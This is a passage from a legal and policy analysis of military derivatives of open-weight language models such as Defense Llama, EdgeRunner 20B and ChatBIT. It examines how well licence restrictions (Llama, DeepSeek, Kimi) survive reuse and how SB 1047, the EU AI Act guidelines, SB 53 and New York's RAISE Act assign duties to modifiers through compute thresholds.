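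Defense Llama's customers are American government users, who can access it only through Scale AI's Donovan platform. Tadross said they already included some people in the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or a field such as cyber, but would not name the networks or units. Scale AI's *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense* lists target analysis among the intended uses. No comparable claim of military access exists for ChatBIT, but Scale AI's claim does not show how much military staff used Defense Llama or whether it influenced any decision.

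Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025) reports that Meta, whose base model Scale AI had modified, took a 49% stake in the company in June 2025, in a $14 billion deal, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. Scale AI later announced a Defense Department deal worth up to $100 million. Meta's ties to Scale AI would make it harder to divide responsibility between the two companies than between Meta and the makers of ChatBIT, who had no known dealings with Meta.

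### EdgeRunner 20B

The best-documented military derivative comes from an American company, EdgeRunner AI. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company adapted gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open-weight model, for soldiers who may have no connection to a data centre. The base model produces about 23 tokens a second on a MacBook Air, which is faster than most people read.

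They trained it on 1.6 million question-and-answer records, which other language models wrote from military documents and websites:

1. One model summarised each document.
2. A second model took the summary and a section of the document, and wrote several questions and answers about it.
3. A third model graded each pair, and either passed it, corrected a minor fault or threw it out.

EdgeRunner 20B is therefore a derivative of gpt-oss-20b and is also partly distilled from the models that generated its training data. FitzGerald and colleagues do not name those models, so even in this unusually open case, outsiders know the origin of the weights but not of all the training text.

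The company made four military test sets. It used AI to help write three of them, on combat arms (mainly infantry), combat medicine and general military knowledge, and three US Army officers checked the questions. A former Army cyber expert wrote the fourth, on cyber, from scratch. Another language model, derived from Llama, compared each answer with a reference answer and marked it correct, partly correct or incorrect. This improves on the word-matching scores that Zhang and colleagues used for ChatBIT, because a correct answer in different words can still be marked correct.

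FitzGerald and colleagues withheld the absolute scores and published relative errors. Let e be a model's error rate, and let e₀ be the error rate of GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, on its medium reasoning setting. Then

relative error = 100 × (e − e₀) / e₀.

Each cell below gives EdgeRunner 20B's relative error, then GPT-5's at the same reasoning setting, then the outcome for EdgeRunner. This setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Errors are relative to GPT-5 on the medium setting, so −27 means 27% less error. A tie means the difference was not statistically significant.

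| Test set | Questions | Low reasoning | Medium reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms | 180 | −4 / +1, tie | −27 / 0, tie | −28 / +10, win |
| Combat medic | 446 | +22 / +33, tie | +32 / 0, tie | +52 / −10, loss |
| Cyber | 142 | +104 / +65, tie | +39 / 0, tie | +43 / +57, tie |
| General military | 5,000 | +10 / +4, loss | −5 / 0, win | −6 / −1, win |

In total, EdgeRunner had three wins, two losses and seven ties against GPT-5. The paper's title claims parity with GPT-5 on military tasks, which is generous. On the cyber questions, EdgeRunner made 39% more errors than GPT-5 at medium reasoning, and this counts as a tie only because a test of 142 questions is too small to rule out chance. The 5,000-question set provides firmer evidence, and on it the two models differed at every setting, but not by much. EdgeRunner's worst result was in combat medicine at high reasoning,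 where it made about 69% more errors than GPT-5, though a medic with a laptop and no network might still find it useful.

The three AI-assisted test sets came from the same pipeline as the training data, though with substantially different prompts. The company searched for and removed overlapping questions and answers, but similar phrasing and source material could still have favoured EdgeRunner. EdgeRunner won nothing on the cyber set, the only one written without AI. The relative scores also don't show how good either model is. If GPT-5's error rate on combat arms was 10%, EdgeRunner's was about 7%, but if GPT-5's was 40%, EdgeRunner's was about 29%. An army might accept a 7% error rate but not 29%. The company keeps the questions secret for national security reasons, although American service members and civil servants can ask to audit them.

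FitzGerald and colleagues give no military scores for gpt-oss-20b before fine-tuning, which is a more serious gap. Without them, readers can't tell how much of EdgeRunner's performance came from the 1.6 million training records. A version trained for one pass through the data scored almost as well on general military knowledge as the final model, which was trained for ten. Either the model learned most of the material in the first pass, or the base model could already answer many of the questions.

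The EdgeRunner paper also compares the model with gpt-oss-20b on six public tests of general ability, including school mathematics, graduate-level science and following instructions. Each test was run at three reasoning settings, giving 18 comparisons. One caption names GPT-5 as the baseline, but the zeros that mark the baseline are in the row for gpt-oss-20b. EdgeRunner did significantly worse in one comparison, school mathematics at low reasoning, where it had about 29% more error. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 18, so the fine-tuning probably did little damage to the abilities tested. The tests did not cover safety behaviour, and the company says it is still preparing tests of how often the model refuses military requests.

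FitzGerald and colleagues all work for the company that sells the product, and they don't report that any military unit has used it. They cite earlier work on TRACLM, a model for the US Army that was trained on unclassified documents.

### Open weights on classified networks in 2026

By late 2025 OpenAI's open-weight models had attracted interest well beyond EdgeRunner. CSET's *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025) summarises a WIRED report that the armed forces and contractors saw potential in systems they could customise and run offline. The Pentagon then formally opened its classified networks to such models. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, from the War Department (the administration's name for the Defense Department), announced deals with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

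The agreements cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the department's standards for cloud systems that handle classified data. Level 7 is the stricter of the two. In DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, calls open source a new effort for the department. That can only be true of department-wide purchasing, because Scale AI said in 2024 that Defense Llama was already on classified networks.

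NVIDIA and Reflection are the two suppliers most clearly linked to open weights. TechSpot, a technology news site, reports that NVIDIA's agreement centres on its open Nemotron models, which the Pentagon can inspect and modify. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* says that the software company Palantir is bringing Nemotron to government networks with no outside connection. Reflection signed its agreement before it had announced a model. Lambert dates its first model, Beam, to October 2026, but the weights had not been released by mid-month.

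The official release names no models and mentions no derivatives, so the Pentagon may be running Nemotron exactly as NVIDIA published it. In May, DefenseScoop could not determine which of the eight companies already had authority to operate on the networks.

The classified systems known to be in heavy use seem to run on closed models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that users of Maven, the military's main AI-assisted targeting and intelligence system, had moved from Anthropic's models to versions of ChatGPT and Grok. The move followed a dispute in which Anthropic sought to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on using them for "all lawful purposes". The dispute gives the Pentagon a reason to want open weights, because a supplier cannot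 withdraw model weights that the military already holds.

A military can also have a closed model trained on its classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan for companies such as OpenAI and xAI to train copies of their models on this data in accredited data centres. Outsiders could not inspect the weights of either the original model or the military version.

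### Models from other governments

Among other states, the clearest public cases are civilian. AI Singapore, a government-backed research programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages. It built earlier versions on Llama and Google's Gemma, and one 2025 version on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. AI Singapore names the base model and publishes its own weights, so anyone can compare the two.

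Ukraine's digital ministry and the mobile operator Kyivstar announced in December 2025 that they would build a national language model on Gemma. Civilian organizations commissioned the model, but a country at war could easily find military uses for it. The origin of a national model is not always clear, even when its developers name a base, and South Korea has had a public dispute over borrowed weights.

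Israel has the best-known military project outside the United States and China. *The Guardian* and *+972 Magazine* reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was training an Arabic-language model on intercepted Palestinian communications. Their reporting concentrated on the training data, which indicates the model's purpose but not whether Unit 8200 started from published weights. If the unit trained the model from scratch, the model is not a derivative, even if it closely resembles one in use.

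### Comparing the American and Chinese evidence

Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, while only a few American military derivatives are publicly known by name. These figures don't establish that China has more derivatives. Many of the Chinese documents describe experiments, and some don't involve a language model. American companies announce products to attract customers, and they have little reason to publicise failed or classified experiments.

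The United States also discloses less than the number of press releases suggests. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept obtained this detail by suing for documents. Reporters have no comparable way to obtain the PLA's files, but Chinese tenders sometimes name the models a military buyer wants, which the Pentagon's announcement of its eight agreements does not.

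ChatBIT and EdgeRunner 20B can be compared more evenly because both have published papers with test results. EdgeRunner's team used 16 times as many training records and a better scoring method, and also measured general ability. But they started with a 2025 model, while ChatBIT's builders probably used one from early 2023, so the gap between the two reflects the base models available at the time more than the skill of either military's engineers.

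## The case for licence terms that bind every later version

The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* reports that Meta responded to the news about ChatBIT by saying that military use already violated Llama's terms. Supporters of such terms argue that the developer is well placed to know which uses are dangerous because it trained and tested the model. It can forbid those uses in the licence and require each recipient to pass the ban on. No legislature has to act first, and researchers and businesses can still get the weights.

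In 2024, Meta responded to a US federal agency's questions about the risks of open models in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice. Meta cited Llama 2's ban on specific high-risk uses as part of its answer, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025).

Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) are a general form of the same idea. They add restrictions on use, such as a ban on surveillance or on generating misinformation, to an ordinary open-source licence. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) credits the framework to Danish Contractor and colleagues. Under a typical RAIL licence, a modifier may sell a derivative, keep its weights private or publish it on different terms, as long as the new terms include the original restrictions. The restrictions should then apply to every later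 version.

### The Llama 2 licence, clause by clause

Under Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023), a user accepts the terms by clicking "I Accept" or "by using or distributing any portion or element" of the model. The second route matters for people who get their copy from somewhere other than Meta, but it is legally weaker. Henderson and Lemley, who teach at Princeton and Stanford, explain that American courts generally enforce "clickwrap" agreements, which require a click to accept, while "browsewrap" agreements, which treat merely using a site as acceptance, are not enforceable. Meta requires the click on its official download pages, but other people regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing. Anyone who downloads one of those copies has a good argument that they never accepted the licence.

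Clause 1.b.iv of the Llama 2 licence requires users to follow Meta's Acceptable Use Policy, which Meta publishes alongside the licence. Users may not use Llama 2, or let others use it, for activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm". The examples include military uses, warfare, espionage and anything that falls under US arms-export rules. The wording clearly covers a model that selects targets, but an army office that uses Llama 2 to edit memos could argue that nobody is at risk of injury.

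Clause 1.b.i of the Llama 2 licence requires anyone who gives the model or a derivative to a third party to include a copy of the agreement. Clause 1.b.iii also requires a short copyright notice in copies of Meta's materials. Both duties apply only when someone gives the model to someone else, so an army that fine-tunes Llama 2 and keeps the result on its own network has to do neither.

Giving someone a copy of an agreement also doesn't mean they have accepted it. Henderson and Lemley point out that a contract binds only the people who made it, and that courts dislike terms that try to control what later recipients do with something the first party does not own. A recipient with a copy of the agreement is at least on notice, so Meta has a better case against them than against someone who found the weights without it.

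Llama 2's licence did not require a modifier to mention Llama in a derivative's name, but later licences do. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* and *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* require the name of any derivative that someone makes available to begin with "Llama". This is an easy way to keep lineage visible without a technical test, but it works only for modifiers who publish their models and follow the rule.

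If a user breaks Meta's licence terms, Meta may end the agreement, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. A developer of ordinary open-source software enforces the equivalent threat through copyright. The developer owns the code, so a user who breaks the conditions loses permission to copy it, and the developer can sue for infringement. Copyright binds everyone, including people who never agreed to a contract.

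Henderson and Lemley think weights probably have no copyright to enforce. The US Copyright Office requires a human author with creative control over the work. A developer chooses the data and training method, but an automated process sets the billions of individual numbers. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

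The best counterargument is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people cannot read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler produces object code from a program that a human wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form. That seems right to the extent that copyright depends on authorship, but they were predicting what courts would do. When they wrote, no developer had sought damages or an injunction to enforce its AI terms.

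Without copyright, Meta would have to sue for breach of contract, but federal copyright law can override a contract claim that amounts to a private copyright. American appeal courts disagree about when it does. Henderson and Lemley expect restrictions on harmful use to fare better than bans on building competing products, because harmful-use restrictions concern the purpose of the use more than the copying. A military ban is presumably a restriction on harmful use, which would make it one of the more enforceable terms in the licence, provided that Meta can find a defendant who accepted it.

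### Which terms would have bound ChatBIT

ChatBIT's builders most likely started from the first Llama. Meta released that model's weights only to approved applicants, beginning in February 2023, for non-commercial research and under an agreement that also ruled out military purposes. Someone leaked the weights online about a week after the release began.

If one of the Beijing universities applied for access and received it, the university accepted the agreement and broke it by building a chatbot for military intelligence, even if the project was academic. If the researchers used a leaked copy, they may never have seen the agreement. Meta would then have to argue that they accepted the terms by using the model, or that Meta holds copyright in the weights, and both arguments are weak.

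The Llama 2 licence, by contrast, allows fine-tuning and does not limit users to research, so the only breach would have been the military purpose. The builders could have replied that answering questions about an American laboratory harms nobody. But they also named command decision-making as a future use, which is much harder to defend as harmless. They might also have had to supply a copy of the agreement, since they came from three separate institutions, and a university that sent the weights to the Academy of Military Science would have been giving them to a third party. They would not have had to put "Llama" in the model's name.

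Meta was probably right that ChatBIT broke its terms, whichever version the researchers used, but it would probably struggle to win a lawsuit. The Llama 2 licence requires disputes to be heard in California courts, where suing a foreign military is difficult.

### DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, once had a stricter military ban than Meta's. Its October 2023 licence prohibits using its models or their derivatives "For military use in any way", with no mention of injury (DeepSeek, 2023). Anyone who distributes a derivative must include the restrictions as an enforceable term in the agreement covering it and tell recipients about them. DeepSeek says in an FAQ that it adapted the text from OpenRAIL, a RAIL licence, and that anyone who modifies a model may choose other terms for the derivative only if they keep the restrictions.

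DeepSeek's licence deals with one weakness in Meta's, because each recipient makes a contract with whoever supplied the model. However, the party best placed to sue a recipient may be the previous modifier, who might not care about the breach. DeepSeek also made its copyright licence irrevocable and did not give itself Meta's power to demand deletion. It reserved a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but this does not help on a network it cannot reach.

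Chinese law governs the DeepSeek licence, and disputes go to the courts where the company is based. Those courts could enforce the licence against a Chinese military institute far more easily than a Californian court could, but DeepSeek seems very unlikely to sue one.

DeepSeek's licence also covers distillation. A model counts as a derivative if its builder trained it on a DeepSeek model's outputs so that it would perform similarly. Llama 2's licence instead forbids using the model's outputs to improve any other large language model. In *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, one participant argues that such a clause can bind someone who downloaded the weights and accepted the licence. Someone who only queried the model through an online service, or collected published outputs, may never have seen the licence. The same participant doubts that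 the clause deters much, given the cost of proving that one model was distilled from another.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which permits any use. *DeepSeek-R1*, another discussion on the same forum, quotes the company's reason, "clear open access", and notes that V2 and V3 carried the older licence. A PLA unit running V3 under that older licence would have been in breach, but one running R1 would not. According to IANS's summary, the 2026 procurement notices name DeepSeek but not a version.

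Alibaba released Qwen3 in 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which also has no military ban. Moonshot AI releases Kimi under its *Modified MIT License* (2025), which keeps the MIT licence's usual permission to use, change and sell the software "without restriction" but requires large commercial products to credit the model. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* page lists the January 2026 model under this licence.

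| Licence | Example | Military use | Duties when distributing a derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Community License | Llama 2 | Forbidden, among activities that risk death or injury | Supply the agreement |
| DeepSeek License 1.0 | DeepSeek-V3 | Forbidden "in any way" | Supply the licence, mark changes and bind recipients to the same restrictions |
| MIT | DeepSeek-R1 | No restriction | Keep the copyright notice and licence text |
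| Apache 2.0 | Qwen3 | No restriction | Supply the licence, keep notices and mark changed files |
| Modified MIT | Kimi K2.5 | No restriction | Keep the notice and, above a size threshold, display the model's name |

The trend is a problem for supporters of restrictive terms, because a military buyer that wants to stay within the law can choose a model with no ban on military use. One developer's restriction limits what an army can do only if that developer's model is much better than the unrestricted ones.

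### Composer 2 and the duty to give credit

Cursor, an American company that makes AI coding tools, launched a model called Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it was derived from Kimi K2.5. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor continued Kimi's training on a large body of data, mostly code, and then applied reinforcement learning.

A post in the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!* quotes Kimi's licence. It requires a company to prominently display the model's name if a product using the model or a derivative has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Natural 20, a newsletter, put Cursor's reported revenue at $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month. If that is right and most of it came from products using Composer 2, Cursor was far above the revenue threshold.

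An outsider found the omission within hours. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* describes how a developer called Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program on their own computer and found the Kimi model's identifier in plain text. Cursor then confirmed the finding. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, says in eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model came from the base. That may be a fair point about who did the work, but the attribution clause covers derivatives regardless of how much the modifier added.

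Cursor may not have broken the licence. Moonshot said Cursor was authorised through a commercial partnership arranged by Fireworks AI (Particle.news, *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*). Such an agreement could have replaced the duty to display the name. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that leaving Kimi out of the announcement was a mistake, and the company named Kimi K2.5 when it launched Composer 2.5 in May. Digital Applied (2026), a technology firm's blog, still described the attribution question as publicly unresolved.

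Supporters of licences can take some encouragement from this, since Cursor eventually credited Moonshot without a lawsuit. But it did so because of a careless identifier and because the public could inspect the traffic. A model on a classified network is very unlikely to be exposed this way, and an army has less reason than a software company to fear bad publicity among programmers.

### How often terms survive

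Several studies have measured what happens to licences when civilian developers reuse models. They found that restrictive terms hold up poorly, although some headline figures exaggerate the problem.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, searched GitHub for code that loads any of roughly 9,000 popular models and compared each model's licence with the application's. Under their rules, the licences conflicted in 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and an application. Most of the conflicts involved a permissively licensed application using a model under an AI-specific licence, the category that includes Llama's licences and RAIL. Only 0.4% of applications kept the AI-specific terms.

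The 35.5% is probably too high as an estimate of actual breaches. Under the European Union's compatibility rules, only 3.2% of the same links conflict, because those rules were written for ordinary software and miss most AI-specific terms. Treating every link as a transfer is also a problem, because an application may only name a model in a line of code, and the user's computer then downloads the weights from Hugging Face. If the application's author never distributed the model, Llama 2's duty to supply the agreement would not apply. The figures are better evidence that someone who reads only the application's licence will rarely learn about a restriction on the model inside it.

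*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. AI-specific licences survived 4.2% of the steps from model to application. This is ten times the earlier figure, so the sample and counting rules clearly matter, but it is still very low. For StarCoder, a code-writing model with an AI-specific licence, 314 of the 321 applications with a known licence had dropped the terms. Permissive licences survived 95.1% of full chains, but many of these matches could be coincidental, because about nine in ten applications in the earlier study had a permissive licence anyway.

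Developers usually fail to keep even a required copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing*, by Jewitt and colleagues, found that when a model supplied both a licence text and a notice, only 5.75% of applications preserved the notice. Keeping the notice is simple, and the developers had no obvious reason to hide where their models came from.

These studies mostly concern applications, whereas a military derivative is a new model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) provides the most relevant evidence, mapping family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The licence changed in 14.98% of the 320,065 links between a parent model and its derivative. If each generation had the same independent chance of a change, about 61% of great-grandchildren would have kept the original licence at every step (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85).

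That is much better than the figures for applications, but it does not show that 85% of military bans survive, because more than 60% of the licences that developers reported were Apache or MIT, which contain no such ban. Licences that did change tended to become looser. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who modifies the model to pass its terms on, yet derivatives that changed it most often switched to Apache or MIT. The researchers suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action.

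These studies cover only published models and code, so they can't measure how often closed military projects comply with a licence. They do show that restrictions get lost even among developers who publish their work, so some armies will probably find a copy of a model with the restrictions already removed.

### Who is within reach of a court

A Jamestown Foundation analysis called terms like Meta's "paper tigers". This seems a fair description of their effect on the PLA. There is no public sign that Meta's ban stopped any Chinese military project, or that Meta tried to enforce it against one.

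Supporters of such terms can reply that armies buy from contractors, who may have foreign customers and assets that a court can seize. Armies may also rely on commercial hosts, who can take down a copy or refuse to serve it. Such firms usually click through the official agreement, so Meta's contract claim against them would avoid the worst problems with acceptance. *Don't Trust the Label* similarly advises developers who need real control to use direct contracts or gated access, since a restrictive licence "is not enforcement" by itself.

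This is the best argument for military bans, but Meta has weakened it by exempting American defence contractors, the military suppliers that a Californian court could most easily reach. Llama's ban now applies mainly to suppliers of countries outside Meta's list of allies, many of which have little to fear from an American judgment. The ban could still deter a multinational company from selling a Llama derivative to one of those countries' armies, but that benefit is fairly narrow.

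Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid than leave it to developers' terms. A statute can apply whether or not copyright protects the weights, and it can bind people who never agreed to those terms.

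## The case for laws that follow a model's ancestry

A public prosecutor can enforce a statute even when the developer does not want to sue. A statute can also stop developers from using their licences to shift responsibility to users. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have voided any contract term that shifted a developer's liability to users in return for access to its products.

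Legislators still have to choose who along the chain owes the duty. They could keep the original developer answerable for derivatives, as California has tried, or transfer duties to the modifier once a change is large enough, as the European Union has. They could also add up the computation along the chain and regulate any model whose total is high, which California has tried too. All three approaches rely heavily on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because a company can estimate it before anyone tests the model.

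### SB 1047 and the original developer

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill applied to "covered models", which were trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It required developers to assess, before releasing a covered model, whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty chemical attack or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also required them to take reasonable care to build in safeguards against such harm from the model and its derivatives, and barred them from releasing the model if either posed an unreasonable risk.

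The bill required the developer's tests to address what others might do to the model later, including fine-tuning it and removing its safeguards. This is a demanding standard for an open-weight model, because a developer could not meet it just by showing that the published version refuses dangerous requests.

Other duties covered only the derivatives that the developer controlled. It had to be able to shut these down and had to report safety incidents involving them. Meta would not have had to recall a copy from an army's network, but it would have had to consider, before publishing the weights, what an army or anyone else might make from them.

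A fine-tuner who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model, which needed its own tests and safeguards. Below that threshold, the legislature seems to have meant the original developer to remain responsible, but the definition of "covered model derivative" contains what looks like a drafting mistake. It includes copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, this excludes fine-tunes that cost $10 million or less, which are nearly all of them.

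The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill states the takeover threshold without a dollar test, so the legislature probably added the $10 million later and put it into both definitions. A court might have read the clause in light of its purpose. It could also have relied on another part of the definition, which covers any copy of a covered model "combined with other software", a description that fits almost every working chatbot.

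The bill defined a "person" as an individual, company or other non-governmental body, so a company such as Scale AI could have counted as a developer, but a military unit could not, however much it spent. The bill's requirements would not have applied where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. ChatBIT is a small, specialised model, although its published results give little reason to think it dangerous.

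### The EU's one-third test

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, roughly whoever develops it and offers it on the European market under their own name. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The Commission's working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

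If modifiers can neither find nor estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a fallback value. This value is a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a base model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for other general-purpose models.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same new data takes more compute, so a fixed threshold would penalise people for choosing a large base model. It set the threshold high because it thinks the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification of that size would change the systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. That division of responsibility is sensible if compute is a good guide to what a developer can foresee.

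A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification, and needs a copyright policy and a public summary only for the data used in it. If the base model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission, assess risks, report incidents and keep the model secure.

The European Commission says few modifications met its test in 2025, and its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". Cursor's Composer 2 seems to be one of the exceptions. Cursor says the base model, Kimi, accounted for only a quarter of the computation. If so, Cursor's own training used three times as much compute as the base, or nine times the threshold. If Cursor offers the model in the EU, it should have a provider's duties under the Commission's test, whatever its private arrangement with Moonshot.

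The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines and has been able to fine providers since August 2026. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes, so the test could apply to a model that a company also sells to civilians, but not to one built only for an army.

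### Adding up compute in California and New York

A year after the veto, California enacted a narrower law, SB 53. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer could therefore turn an unregulated base model into a frontier model by modifying it with enough additional compute.

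It is less clear that the modifier would then have any legal duties. Suppose one company trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25. The result, at 1.1 × 10^26, is a frontier model. But a "frontier developer" is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. Neither company used that much itself, so on a literal reading the model has no frontier developer. A regulator could argue that the second company "used" all the computation that went into the weights it started from, but that is a strained reading of the word.

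*New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether doing so brings them under such laws. This is prudent until a court settles the wording. Adding up the compute works much better when a single company keeps training its own model, because that company has used all of it.

The duties are also lighter than SB 1047's. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model it deploys, with details such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. The report does not have to name a base model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that the law does not make developers liable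 for downstream harm.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as signed in December 2025, covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley reports that the amendment removed the distillation provision.

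The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) match California's and take effect on 1 January 2027. A distilled model will count only if it passes 10^26 operations, not counting the teacher model's compute, because its builder has not modified the teacher's weights. If the builder trained an existing base model on the teacher's answers, the base model's compute should count. The change probably makes little difference to the Chinese military cases, because a small model trained to summarise code, like the one from PLA Unit 96941, would almost certainly have cost less than $5 million anyway.

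Hochul's memo on signing the first version also includes a provision for incidents involving a model that an unaffiliated third party has modified. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the provision, which lets the original developer describe the limits of its knowledge in its report. Developers of open-weight models would need this often, since they have no logs from copies that other people run.

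### One fine-tuning run under three laws

A contractor might fine-tune a 13-billion-parameter model, originally trained on a trillion tokens, on 100,000 records of 500 tokens each. ChatBIT's base model was this size and was fine-tuned on about this many records, but the record length is an assumption. Under a common rule, training takes six operations per parameter per token, two to compute a prediction and four to work out how each weight should change.

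Base model: 6 × 13 billion × 1 trillion = 7.8 × 10^22 operations

One pass of fine-tuning: 6 × 13 billion × 50 million = 3.9 × 10^18 operations

Fine-tuning as a share of the base: 0.005%

The parameter count appears in both lines and cancels out, so the ratio is 50 million tokens to a trillion. The EU's test therefore depends on whether the modifier trained on a third as many tokens as the original developer. To meet it, this contractor would need about 333 billion tokens, or about 6,700 passes through the same records. LoRA would require even less computation, because the software does not have to calculate corrections for the frozen weights.

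SB 1047's main thresholds of $100 million and 10^26 operations imply a price of about $1 per 10^18 operations, so one pass would cost about $4.

A base model trained with 7.8 × 10^22 operations is too small for the American laws to cover and is just below the EU's usual threshold for a general-purpose model. The table treats it as covered anyway to show where each design would place the duty.

| Law | What would make the contractor responsible | Who has the duty in this case |
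|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | At least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million | The original developer, including for derivatives, if a court read past the drafting mistake |
| EU guidelines | More than 2.6 × 10^22 operations, a third of the base | The original provider, for the base model; nobody has to document the modification |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, used by the contractor itself | The original developer, for the model it released; the contractor owes nothing |

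The result does not depend on the exact thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* describes the Commission's preliminary guidelines, under which a provider's changes to its own model could create a distinct model if they used about 3 × 10^21 operations. That threshold is still nearly 800 times the compute in this example.

EdgeRunner 20B also falls well short of the EU's lower fallback value. Its training made ten passes through 1.6 million records. If those records also averaged 500 tokens, and all 20 billion of the model's parameters took part in every step, those passes used about 9.6 × 10^20 operations, or 3% of the fallback value.

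Someone who does an ordinary military fine-tune would therefore have no duty under any of the three laws. SB 1047 never took effect, but it is the most relevant design for this problem because it is the only one that would have expressly required the original developer to take care over what derivatives might do.

### Disclosing the base model

Legislators could instead require everyone who sells or supplies a model to disclose what it descends from. A buyer could then find out which base model to investigate, and a regulator would know which developer to question. Disclosure would not establish who is to blame for a derivative.

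At present, a buyer may not know a model's ancestry. Townsend (2026), in *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?*, reports research by the networking company Cisco showing that country-of-origin labels can obscure a model's upstream dependencies and inherited behaviour. An American company can fine-tune a Chinese model and truthfully describe the product as American-made.

The US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China took up this problem in a joint investigation. The Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026) lists the provenance of Chinese models and how companies repackage them among its subjects. The committees sought documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. In the resulting November report, the two chairmen note that a user can download a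 model once, adapt and rename it, and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They consider such derivatives far harder to trace than the Huawei equipment that American networks had to remove.

The report's 12 recommendations include a standard for where models are sourced from and an AI bill of materials, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The committees also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Such a ban depends on disclosure, because an agency cannot exclude a Qwen derivative without knowing that the product contains Qwen.

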